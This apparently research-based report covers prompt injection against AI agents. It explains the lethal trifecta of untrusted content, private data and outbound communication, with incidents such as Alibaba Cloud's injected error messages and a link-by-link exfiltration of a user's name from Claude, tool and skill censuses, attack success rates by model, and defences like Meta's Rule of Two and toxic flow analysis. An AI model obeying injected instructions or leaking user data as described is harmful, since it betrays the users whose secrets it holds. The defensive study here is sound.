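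A field test suggests that attackers would find agents that follow such instructions. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes an experiment from June 2026 in which the security company Tenet used fake bug reports to reach programming assistants. Assistants at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test code, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet says that an attacker could have used a malicious package instead to expose cloud keys and other developer secrets. Tenet reported the problem to the service Sentry, which responded by filtering out the specific text used in the test. This filter would not stop an attacker who used different text.

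The clearest recent attempt to extract private information came from Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud provider. In December 2026, a developer whose agent was using the company's official command-line tool began to receive strange error messages. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the messages contained requests for the agent to send back the computer's login name, an email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own instructions and tools. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the messages, called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop returning them as prompts.

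The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no sign that any other user's agent did, though Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. The case also shows a limit to the advice Cursor's team gave about trusted content, because these instructions came from the genuine service, over a connection with a valid security certificate, in reply to queries the developer wanted the agent to make.

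A successful theft might never become public, because the victim may not notice it. The EchoLeak email instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen a normal answer with, at most, a broken image. A Copilot Cowork user would have received the weekly summary they asked for, while the attacker's server would have logged the download links.

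## How common is the full combination, and how often do attacks on it succeed?

A successful theft may never become public, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to how exposed agents are. Researchers have instead counted the tools, servers and finished agents that have all three capabilities, and have attacked agents in tests. Few individual tools or servers have all three, but nearly every finished agent does. The attacks' success rate ranges from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model and the test.

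### A census of MCP tools

Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 MCP servers from two public directories and a community list, and recorded the 12,230 tools the servers offered. They looked for the three capabilities but gave them slightly different names. An "external ingestion" tool fetches text that an attacker may have written, a "privacy access" tool reads sensitive data, and a "network access" tool can send any text to an outside address.

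A language model first read each server's tool descriptions and proposed labels, which three reviewers checked and settled by majority vote. This left 5,666 tools that might have at least one of the capabilities. The researchers then had a real agent application call these tools. Where they could, they planted fake secrets and marked web content to see whether a tool did what its description suggested. They confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total.

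Of the confirmed tools, 1,043 had one capability, 17 had two and 2 had all three. One tool with all three runs any command on the user's computer, so it can download a page, open a file and upload the contents. Among the servers, 128 could take in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out. In total, 370 servers could do at least one of these, and 2 could do all three.

These figures are probably underestimates. About 30% of the servers needed an account with an outside service that the researchers could not easily get, for instance because sign-up required a credit card or a company login. Others needed elaborate supporting software or didn't run reliably. Of the 5,666 suspected tools, 1,062 were confirmed. Some of the rest lack the capability, and others could not be tested. Servers that need a login are also the most likely to hold private data.

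The labels are also narrow. Only 3 of the 54 servers for communication and email are labeled as sources of outside text, although anyone can write to a mailbox. Only six tools are labeled as both taking in outside text and sending text out, but any tool that opens a web address the agent chooses can leak data through that address.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a larger study by Stein, who monitored 177,436 tools. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of tools that change something outside the agent, rather than only read, rose from 27% to 65%. Outsiders can't see every such change, but more of these tools probably means more ways for data to leave the agent.

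### What happens when a user installs several servers

Two of the 1,360 servers, about 0.15%, have the full combination on their own. But an agent that uses several servers at once has the capabilities of all of them. The census counts can be used to calculate how fast the risk grows as an agent adds servers.

Suppose a user installs n servers, each drawn at random from the 1,360. As before, U, P and E stand for untrusted content, private data and external communication. Let q(U) be the share of servers without U, q(UP) the share with neither U nor P, and so on. The chance that the n servers together have all three capabilities is:

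1 − [q(U)ⁿ + q(P)ⁿ + q(E)ⁿ] + [q(UP)ⁿ + q(UE)ⁿ + q(PE)ⁿ] − q(UPE)ⁿ

The formula uses inclusion-exclusion. The first bracket removes the draws in which no server has U, no server has P or no server has E. Draws that lack two capabilities get removed twice, so the second bracket adds them back once. The last term corrects the count for draws that lack all three.

In the census, 1,232 servers lack U, 1,205 lack P and 1,264 lack E. 1,081 lack both U and P, 1,140 lack both U and E, 1,114 lack both P and E, and 992 lack all three. For ten servers, the formula gives 1 − 1.151 + 0.408 − 0.043 = 0.214, or about 21%.

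| Servers drawn at random | Chance of all three, by the census labels | Chance if every source of outside text can also leak data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 6% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 16% |
| 10 | 21% | 43% |
| 20 | 60% | 78% |

The right-hand column allows for leaks through web addresses. Its figures are too high, because some servers that take in outside text only query one fixed service. A fair figure for random draws probably lies between the two columns.

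Very little of this 21% risk comes from single servers that have all three capabilities. The chance that at least one of ten random servers has all three is about 1.5%, so a reviewer who checked the servers one at a time would miss nearly all of the risk.

The paper's counts of servers with exactly one, two or three capabilities sum to 368, not the stated 370. The calculation above uses 368, and using 370 would change the five-server figure from 4.4% to 4.6%.

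*MCP Poses Security Risks* reports a much steeper estimate from Golan Yosef of the security company Pynt, with the risk rising from 9% with one server to 92% with ten. The one-server figure is about sixty times the census share, so Yosef must have counted a wider range of dangers or used a very different set of servers.

Users don't choose servers at random. Someone who wants help with office work will probably install servers for web pages, files and email, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a common combination. Those three servers together have the full combination, while three chosen at random have about a 1% chance of it. Other users install one or two servers for a narrow purpose and don't get the full combination. The table shows how quickly capabilities accumulate, but it can't show what share of users are exposed.

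Server counts also leave out the tools that come with the agent. As the Cursor case showed, a programming agent may be able to read files and make web requests before its user installs anything. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* rates 100 finished agents instead of their parts and finds the lethal trifecta in nearly all of them. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) puts the share at 98%.

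Adversa AI sells security services and scored the agents from public evidence, not by attacking them. Its third condition, "outbound action", may also be broader than the ability to send private data to an attacker. Still, the contrast with two servers in 1,360 isn't surprising, since an agent isn't much use as an assistant if it can't read its user's files, look anything up or send anything.

### Pairs of agent skills

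Users can also extend an agent with skills, like those that Zhou and colleagues combined. Spera's theorem shows that two safe components can be unsafe together, but not how often this happens. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by studying 1,520 skills on ClawHub, a public registry for the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

A keyword scanner assigned each skill any of eight capabilities, such as reading files, using credentials or sending data over the network. Ten combinations of capabilities counted as forbidden, including reading files and sending data out, or downloading a program, saving it and running it. By this test, 869 skills were unsafe on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, of which 47,075 (22.25%) matched a forbidden combination when the two skills' capabilities were combined.

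Most of these matches were false alarms. The scanner matches words as well as code, so a phrase such as "no API keys needed" could count as using credentials. A human reviewer checked 200 matches, and after weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). If the matches for each pair are either all correct or all false alarms, about 4% of pairs are risky.

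Ten skills form 45 pairs. At a rate of four per cent, ten skills drawn at random from the 651 would therefore contain nearly two risky pairs on average, even though all ten had passed inspection.

The estimate depends heavily on that one reviewer, who saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding. The reviewer never overruled the models in the 159 cases where they agreed, which may mean the models were right or that their answers influenced the reviewer. The figure also covers more than data theft. One of the ten combinations is called "lethal trifecta" but consists of credentials, file access and network access. The researchers left out untrusted content because they saw it as part of how an attack arrives, not as a property of a skill.

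Wang and colleagues also tested whether a dangerous pair makes a model more likely to do harm. They gave six models the same direct request, to download a script and run it, and varied only which skills the system prompt listed. The models complied most often when it listed no skills.

| Skills in the system prompt | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the dangerous pair | 11 or 12 of 18, depending on the skill |
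| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The dangerous pair | 11 of 18 |

The pair of skills evidently did not make these six models more willing. But the models had no working tools in this test, and the researchers judged only their written answers. The control therefore measures only willingness and can't show what changes when a second skill gives an agent a capability it lacked.

The request also came from the user, not from hidden text. In a separate set of 27 trials with injected instructions, some aimed at stealing data or credentials, the Claude models tested made no forbidden tool calls.

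Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, gave agents working skills in a simulated environment. Their main test had 150 cases, each with one skill that finds something, such as the devices on a network, and another that acts on it, such as by changing a device's settings. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent used the second skill on the same target that the first skill had found.

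Agents caused harm in 0% of trials with only the finding skill and in 1.4% with only the acting skill. With both skills and a neutrally worded task, they caused harm in an average of 33.6% of trials across nine models. The average rose to 35.9% when the task told the agent to use both skills.

The figures for single skills are low partly because the harm is defined in a way that requires both skills. An agent without the finding skill has no found target to act on, and an agent without the acting skill can't change anything. The jump from about 1% to 34% therefore confirms a requirement that was already built into the definition.

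Harm rates varied widely between models. In the neutral condition, DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Newer models were not always safer, as GPT-5.5 caused harm in 48.1% of trials and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, in 4.4%. Since all nine models had the same skills, the averages of 34% and 36% depend mostly on which models the researchers included.

Resistance to one kind of combination doesn't carry over to another either. In a second test by Xie and colleagues, a skill for reviewing other skills approved a harmful one, and the agent then decided whether to install it. Claude Opus 4.5 refused in all 401 trials without the approval and installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials with it.

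### How much depends on the model

The skill studies offer little evidence on data theft through hidden text, because Wang and colleagues ran only a few trials of it. Zhao and colleagues tested it more thoroughly. They assembled ten toolchains, each with one tool to take in outside text, one to read private data and one to send that data out. They planted instructions in text the first tool would take in, then gave Cursor a routine request, such as opening a web page.

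Nine of the ten toolchains leaked data at least once in ten trials each, and attacks succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials. A toolchain made up of a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail leaked data in 8 of its 10 trials. Another, using only tools from a single Microsoft 365 server, read a hostile email, went through older messages and sent them out in 3 of 10.

Some tool sets with all three capabilities are much easier to exploit than others. The toolchain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a tool for reading work plans and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. The researchers think these tools were too unrelated for the model to move naturally from one to the next.

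The researchers next kept the web fetcher, file reader and Gmail but varied the model. They tested three wordings of the attack in five agent applications, running each wording five times per application. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75 and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. The application also mattered, at least for GPT-4.1, which had nine of its twelve leaks in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

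Two of the seven models tested were safe against these attacks, even with all three capabilities and no human approval. (One of the seven was Cursor's "Auto" setting, which chooses a model for the user.) But the test used only three wordings, and the researchers did not adapt them after a model resisted.

The researchers also switched off approval prompts throughout, which would make an attack easier than it would be against a careful user. However, they cite Anthropic usage figures showing that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones also approve everything automatically.

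Attacks still succeed against newer models in more realistic tests. LivePI, a benchmark from May 2026, runs OpenClaw on a virtual machine with working email, chat, web access, files and a cryptocurrency wallet, all under the testers' control. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) lists attack success rates of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% for Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% for GLM-5 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

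Attack success rates can vary as much for one model as they do between models. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which separate programming tasks from tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. Across these and the other tests, attack success rates for that model ranged from 0% to nearly 79%.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Rate of harmful outcomes |
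|---|---|
| Prompt injection in a restricted programming environment | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Combining two skills, neutral wording | 1.3% |
| Prompt injection in LivePI | 10.7% |
| Prompt injection through the screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Installing a harmful skill after an endorsement | 25.2% |
| Prompt injection through the screen, up to 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |

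With Anthropic's safeguards on, the last figure fell to 57.1%. A claim that a model resists prompt injection therefore means little unless we know the kind of task, the number of attempts and the safeguards used. The office assistant reads text through tools, so the results from screen-based tasks may not apply to it, but they could apply to an agent that operates the same mailbox through a browser window.

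### Trajectory Labs' test of July 2026

The best result so far for an agent in a product comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked sensitive data, fraud or a stolen password.

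The test compared the latest public versions of Claude Code and Codex as of 17 July. Codex's counterpart to Claude Code's auto mode is called Auto-review, and both agents can also run without such review.

| Agent and model | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

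Attacks on the Claude models almost never succeeded, even without the review. A rate of 0.09% over three models amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were very few for auto mode to prevent. The result of 0 in 720 is therefore due mostly to the models. In Codex, by contrast, the review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. The attacks might be more dangerous to that model's successors than to GPT-5.6 Sol, or Anthropic might have trained the newer models to resist them. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built for the test, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so Codex might now do better.

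When the figures appeared, Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code's users, but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Why a fixed set of attacks does not bound an attacker

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the 720 attempts had been independent, a true rate of 0.4% would still have had about a 5% chance of producing no successes. But the test repeated each of 72 scenarios ten times, and a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. If only the scenarios count as independent, the test can't rule out a true rate of about 4%.

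Even that limit applies only to new attacks of the same kind. Trajectory Labs measured an average over attacks it had already written, but a real attacker can search for the single attack that works best. The attacker can buy the same product, try an instruction and rewrite it based on how the agent responds. An average near zero doesn't rule out an untested attack that nearly always succeeds.

In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, repeated attempts made attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to succeed. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

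If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower figure of 63% suggests that some targets are much harder than others, and that repeating an attack doesn't always work. Even so, a user of Opus 4.5 who looked only at the single-attempt rate would have greatly underestimated the risk from a persistent attacker.

Gray Swan also ran a public competition in which people could invent their own attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, across 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

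Those percentages include every failed draft, so they are a better measure of how much effort an attack takes than of how likely a determined attacker is to fail. At a 0.5% success rate, a participant needed about 200 attempts per success on average, and software could make that many in an afternoon.

The competition also produced 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Attacks developed on one model may therefore fail on another for reasons that have little to do with general robustness. This applies to Trajectory Labs' test, which used attacks developed on Opus 4.7 without adapting them to the models in the results. The test therefore didn't measure the advantage an attacker would gain by practising on Opus 5 itself.

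*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported later that August. Rehberger says it works 80% of the time. This is consistent with the 0 of 720 result, since a model can resist 72 known scenarios and fail on a new one.

Models have continued to improve on fixed tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for prompt injection. This progress helps in practice because an attacker who needs thousands of attempts is more likely to give up or be noticed than one who needs ten.

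An attacker can target many users at once instead of repeatedly attacking one, because instructions hidden on a public web page reach every agent that opens it. If 10,000 agents with all three capabilities read the instructions and only 0.1% follow them, about ten users lose their data.

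## Is an agent safe if it holds only two of the three?

No test can guarantee that a model will ignore the next hidden instruction it reads. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) therefore proposes limiting what an agent can do if it follows one, by allowing an unsupervised agent at most two of three risky properties. An agent that keeps to the rule is much harder to use for theft, but it can still damage files, mislead its user or disclose a secret by mistake. Some of these harms can happen without an attacker.

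### The rule

The first property is that the agent can process untrustworthy inputs. The second is that it can access sensitive systems or private data, and the third is that it can change state or communicate externally. An agent changes state when it alters something, for example by overwriting a file or making a booking.

The rule applies within a session. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context window, Meta says the agent should not act on its own. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

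Meta's main example is an imaginary Email-Bot that summarises new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email telling the bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by letting the bot process only emails from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The developer could instead run it without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment. A third option is to let it send emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

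The first option is difficult because spam and private emails arrive in the same inbox. The security researcher Michael Bargury, in his notes on Meta's post (mbgsec, *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025), calls telling them apart the big problem. Filtering by sender would help, but an attacker who has taken over a friend's account would get past the filter.

Meta restricts the agent's powers because it considers prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all language models. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, found support for this view in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from the same month by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than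 90% of the time against most of them. Willison concluded that the Rule of Two was the best practical advice for developers who have no defence they can rely on.

### A wider third property

Meta's third property includes any change of state as well as external communication, which makes its rule stricter than one based on Willison's trifecta.

Suppose the office assistant loses its web and messaging tools and keeps only mailbox search and document editing. Mailbox search gives it private data and untrusted content. If no outsider can open the documents, the assistant has no external communication, so it doesn't have the lethal trifecta. But editing a document changes state, so under Meta's rule the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta's rule therefore covers an attack that the trifecta leaves out, in which an email tells the assistant to put a false figure in the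 budget.

The second property is also broader than Willison's. It covers access to sensitive systems, such as a company's live servers, even if the agent can't read anything secret on them.

Any agent with the lethal trifecta therefore has all three of Meta's properties. Adversa AI found the trifecta in nearly all of the 100 finished agents it rated, so Meta's rule would require supervision for nearly all of them.

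It is less clear whether "state" includes the agent's own memory. mbgsec guesses that Meta meant only changes to things outside that memory. But it argues that memory will be crucial for agents that keep permanent notes, because a hostile sentence saved there could reach a session that is supposed to start clean.

### What Meta took from Chromium

Meta borrowed the rule's name and form from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the original to 2019. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

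An unsafe language, such as C++, allows bugs that corrupt a program's memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control. A program with high privilege can do anything its user can do. Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that combines all three, because a bug in it would usually be of high or critical severity.

Both rules are meant to limit the damage from a flaw that is expected to remain. Chromium's programmers can also prevent the flaw itself by switching to a memory-safe language such as Rust, but agent developers have no model immune to prompt injection to switch to. Meta's rule is therefore built around the flaw and, in effect, splits Chromium's "high privilege" into two properties, what the agent can reach and what it can do.

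Chromium also has a stricter standard for trusted input, which requires cryptographic proof that the data comes from a company the project can trust. An email from a close friend would not qualify. Even with clear definitions, the rule has been hard to follow completely. Chromium acknowledges that its networking process on Windows is written in C++, handles a lot of untrustworthy data and does not run in a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach) by default.

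### Meta's three permitted pairs

Meta illustrates each permitted pair with a hypothetical agent.

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How Meta limits the other property |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Untrusted content and private data | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | Untrusted content and the power to act | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the request |
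| Internal coding agent | Private data and the power to act | A filter admits text according to who wrote it, and people review what the filter wrongly blocks |

Each of these agents still has the third property to some degree. The travel assistant, for example, still makes bookings and opens web pages. mbgsec notes that Meta restricts the inputs to the assistant's tools, whereas Willison would block the capability. Each design can therefore fail if an attacker finds a gap in the restriction or if the other two properties are enough to cause harm.

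### Untrusted content with private data

An attack on Claude in July 2026 got around a restriction on web addresses. Claude's web fetch tool refused addresses that the model had composed, but as Willison explains, it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude that it had to follow them letter by letter to find its user's profile. Claude followed links that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which the site's owner could read from the sequence of requests.

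Claude had not composed any of those addresses, but each choice among 26 links conveyed about 4.7 bits of information, enough to identify one letter, so a ten-letter name took only ten choices. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. Meta's travel assistant might have resisted the attack, because its addresses must come from trusted sources. A developer who implemented only the ban on addresses constructed by the agent would have left the same vulnerability.

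The assistant's other restriction is human confirmation. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers, who each received one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command during a session. According to Willison, only 13.6% refused it. People may be more careful when they are about to pay for their own holiday, but the figure is too low for a developer to assume they will notice a dangerous request.

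Even if the agent can't send anything, its user can accidentally leak data by clicking a link in a reply or, as with Copilot Cowork, by opening a message. Cowork sent the message to its own user, so allowing emails only to trusted recipients would not have prevented the leak.

An attacker can also use this pair to make the agent give the user a false answer. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits the network requests that could carry data out, but OpenAI says an injection in a web page or uploaded file could still affect a response's accuracy. The injected text doesn't have to contain an obvious command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of self-promotional language added to a research paper, which could affect an agent's assessment of the paper without changing the paper's technical contribution.

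This also weakens human confirmation, because people often base their decision on what the agent tells them. If the travel assistant repeats a hotel website's false claim that rival hotels are full, the user may read the booking request carefully and still approve it. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome. That is reasonable if the user ends up in a disappointing hotel, but less so if the assistant reports false bank details for a large payment.

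### Untrusted content with the power to act

According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta's original diagram showed the three properties as overlapping circles, with each overlap between two circles labelled "Safe" and the centre labelled "Danger".

Willison first praised the rule for covering harms other than theft. On further thought, he objected to labeling an agent "safe" when it handles untrustworthy inputs and can change state, because it could still do harm without access to private data or systems. He added that making an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

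Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without that property may write and communicate freely, but not with systems whose security matters to its user. It might work in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers much of the objection. An agent that can delete a file its user needs has access to a sensitive system, so it has all three properties if it also reads untrusted content. But on this reading, few agents outside a sandbox have only the permitted pair. Developers also have to know in advance which systems are sensitive. They might not count a shared folder, for example, even though an agent could overwrite the only copy of a file in it.

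The definition also covers only consequences for the agent's own user. Meta's research assistant can fill in forms on any website, so a hostile page could make it post spam or submit false complaints to other people. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule does not address.

Some private data also remains. A user who asks the assistant to research a medical condition puts private information in the request, and the assistant can send it to any address. Meta's answer is to inform users how their data might be shared.

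### Private data with the power to act

The coding agent works on a company's internal systems, so the rule requires its developer to keep out untrusted text. Meta suggests filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. mbgsec thinks this sounds very difficult for code, because most commits (recorded changes to a program) have no cryptographic signature proving who made them. Programs also tend to include packages written by strangers.

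Even with a perfect filter, the agent could still make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong database or attaching the wrong file to a message. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* points out that even when every tool call matches the user's intent, sensitive data can cross a boundary it shouldn't. For example, a user may want the agent to send a teammate an update, but not want the update to include a customer's private records.

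An AI agent's mistake led to a data leak inside Meta. In March 2026, The Guardian (2026) reported that an employee had asked for help with an engineering problem on an internal forum, and an AI agent had replied with a solution. The employee implemented it, which exposed a large amount of sensitive user and company data to Meta's engineers for two hours. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that a human could also have given bad advice.

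A person carried out the agent's advice, so the leak didn't require the agent to change anything itself. Having a human between the agent and the system was not enough to prevent it. As Meta says, a human adviser could have caused the same leak, but the Rule of Two would not have prevented that either.

### Secrets that no single tool result reveals

An agent can also disclose something private while doing its task correctly. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares a weekly expense report. It finds a restaurant charge on a bank statement and a matching lunch in the calendar. The contacts list identifies the lunch guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history shows that the user looked up whether non-compete agreements are valid. The assistant infers that the user may be looking for a new job and mentions this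 in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

Nobody has attacked the assistant, and each tool has returned only ordinary information. If all the sources are trusted, the assistant holds only two of the three, which the Rule of Two permits. An approval prompt for the report might help, but only if the user reads the whole report before agreeing to send it.

Qiao and colleagues define this risk with three conditions. Let I be the user's instruction, O = {o₁, …, oₙ} the results the tools return, and S a conclusion about the user that the task doesn't require.

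1. S is sensitive, for example because it concerns the user's health or finances.
2. No single result oᵢ, taken with I, is enough to support S.
3. Some set of at least two results, taken with I, is enough to support S.

"Support" here means that the models that checked the cases judged that S follows with high confidence, not that it follows by strict logic. As in Spera's theorem, parts that are harmless separately become harmful together. But here the parts are pieces of information, so inspecting the agent's tools would not reveal the problem.

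To test how often models disclose such conclusions, the researchers built a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic cases. They started each case with a sensitive conclusion and split it into two to five clues. They put each clue in a tool result that also contained information the task needed, then wrote a harmless request that required all of those results. They added irrelevant tools to bring the total in each case to six.

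The model first chose tools from their descriptions. It then received stored results from those tools and wrote its answer. One language model judged whether the answer completed the task and whether it stated or clearly implied the secret, and a second model checked these judgements. Human reviewers examined 30% of the cases and agreed with the judgements 90.3% of the time.

The six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the secret in 88.6%. Disclosure rates ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rate rose with the number of results that contained a clue.

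| Results needed to infer the secret | Answers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78.7% |
| 3 | 90.9% |
| 4 | 91.4% |
| 5 | 93.4% |

These runs had the models' extended reasoning switched off. With it on, the average for four of the models fell from 89.4% to 81.4%. Adding an instruction to include only what the task required lowered it to 69.8%, though the models then completed slightly fewer tasks. The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B to leave out unnecessary conclusions, and its disclosure rate on a separate set of 500 cases fell from 78.4% to 64.8%.

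The figures don't show how often this happens in real use, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge. They designed every case to contain a secret, whereas most expense reports probably don't. Some of the secrets are fairly mild. In one case, the model is supposed to conceal that a person "has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace". The judge of disclosure sees only the secret and the answer, so the score doesn't distinguish between an answer for a manager and one that only the user will read. The benchmark does show that models rarely hold back such a conclusion unless told to.

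Removing tools only partly solves the problem. An expense assistant hardly needs the user's search history, but without it the assistant could still mention lunch with a competitor's recruiter in the expense report. In the benchmark, the agent needs every result that contains a clue, so removing any of the tools that return those results would make the task impossible.

### What the rule guarantees

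Meta designed the rule to stop an attack from completing the path from untrusted text, through private data or a sensitive system, to a harmful action. Meta says that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risks. This is true where ordinary software enforces the limit. For example, if the office assistant has no tool or other channel for sending data out, no wording in an email can give it one.

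The guarantee is weaker where the limit depends on judgement. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. It also says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and recommends it as a supplement to other protections, such as giving each agent only the access it needs.

Some of the most useful agents don't fit the rule easily. Meta's example is a background process, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta plans to research whether oversight agents could supervise instead. But an attacker may be able to mislead an oversight agent too, if it is a language model that reads the same hostile text.

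## How can a dangerous tool set be recognised before the agent runs?

To follow the Rule of Two or avoid the lethal trifecta, a developer has to know which capabilities an agent's tools provide together. The developer can often work this out from the list of tools before anyone uses the agent. In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025) published a method for this called toxic flow analysis. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that an attacker could use to cause harm, even though each tool is harmless alone. The method is good at detecting dangerous combinations but much worse at estimating how likely an attack is to succeed, and it flags almost every programming agent.

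### How toxic flow analysis works

The method has five steps.

1. List every tool the agent can call, including those built into the application.
2. Mark each tool that can bring in untrusted content, read private data or send information out. A tool can have several marks.
3. Draw a graph of the tools, with an arrow wherever one call could lead to another.
4. Search the graph for paths that run from untrusted content through private data to an exit.
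5. Score each path, so that the developer knows which to deal with first.

Invariant Labs also intended the method to use data from running agents, but these steps need only the agent's configuration. It released the method as part of a scanner called MCP-scan. The security company Snyk announced in June 2025 that it had acquired Invariant Labs, according to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025). Snyk has since renamed the scanner Agent Scan.

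The list can easily miss some tools. When Snyk Labs extended the scanner to Cursor's built-in tools after the Jira attack, users still had to enable that check with an extra option. If the maker of the office assistant had built in all six tools, a scanner that covered only MCP servers would find nothing to examine.

The marks match Willison's three capabilities. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* calls a tool that can send data out a "public sink". The term covers tools that make something public and tools that send a message to an arbitrary phone number.

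A single agent's graph has arrows between all the tools, because all the results go into one context window and the model may call any tool after any other. A dangerous path therefore exists whenever each of the three marks appears on at least one tool, which is the same test as C(T) = {P, U, E}. The search is still useful because it identifies the tools that form each path. In a company with many agents, the graph can also record which agent has access to which servers, as Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* explains.

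A scanner can cover every combination of an agent's tools by checking the full set once, because Spera showed that every part of a safe set is also safe. Invariant Labs says that a proper check must consider every possible combination. Examining each one separately would take 64 checks for six tools and more than a million for twenty.

Snyk suggests scoring each path by how sensitive the data is, how easily an attacker could use the path, how much the agent can access and where the data could go. A path that could send live passwords to any web address would rank above one that could expose unimportant details to an internal system. The score is for setting priorities and doesn't measure the probability of theft.

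### The office assistant's twelve paths

How the office assistant's tools should be marked depends on how its user has set it up. This example assumes that outsiders can't add files to the user's storage or open the user's documents, but that the calendar tool can invite anyone.

| Tool | Marks | Paths that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Read file | Private data | 6 of 12 |
| Search mailbox | Untrusted content, private data | 9 of 12 |
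| Fetch web page | Untrusted content, exit | 8 of 12 |
| Edit document | None | 0 of 12 |
| Create calendar entry | Exit | 4 of 12 |
| Send message | Exit | 4 of 12 |

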